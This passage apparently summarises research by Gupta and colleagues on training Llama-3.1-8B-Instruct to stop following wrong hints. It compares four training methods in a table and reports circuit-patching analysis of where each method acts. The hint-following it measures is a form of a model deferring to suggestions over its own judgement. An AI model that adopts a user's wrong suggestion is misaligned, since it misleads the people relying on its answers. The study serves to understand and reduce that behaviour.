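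Every method reduced the influence of wrong suggestions. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed them on 55.5% of the test questions it could answer correctly without a hint. Training reduced this to between 4.2% (with RMCT) and 35.0% (with BCT). But the model also stopped following correct suggestions. The table shows how often Llama followed each kind of suggestion before and after training, on questions it answered wrongly without a hint.

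| Method | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

This is a hard test of judgement, since a model that can't answer a question may also be unable to tell a good hint from a bad one. It could still learn to resist hints on questions it can answer and follow them on questions it can't. Gupta and colleagues found no sign of this either. Averaged over four hint positions, the models' use of correct hints on questions they got wrong fell more than their use of wrong hints on questions they got right.

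This is partly because a model can satisfy all the training objectives by ignoring the hint. Two variants of BCT accounted for whether the hint was right, but they mostly weakened the training's effect without making the model selective.

The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT eliminated less than a tenth of the cases where the model followed a wrong hint. One possible reason is that a late hint can't mark the options and so influences the answer by a different route, but the experiments don't test this.

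After training, patching the circuit's heads still reversed 60% to 91% of the remaining flips, compared with at most 12% for random heads. The model's answers therefore still pass through these heads, although patching them can supply the right answer even if the hint no longer acts as it did before. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the training's effect, while copying the block after it reproduced at most 8%. These two methods seem to work mainly by changing what reaches the answer-writing heads.
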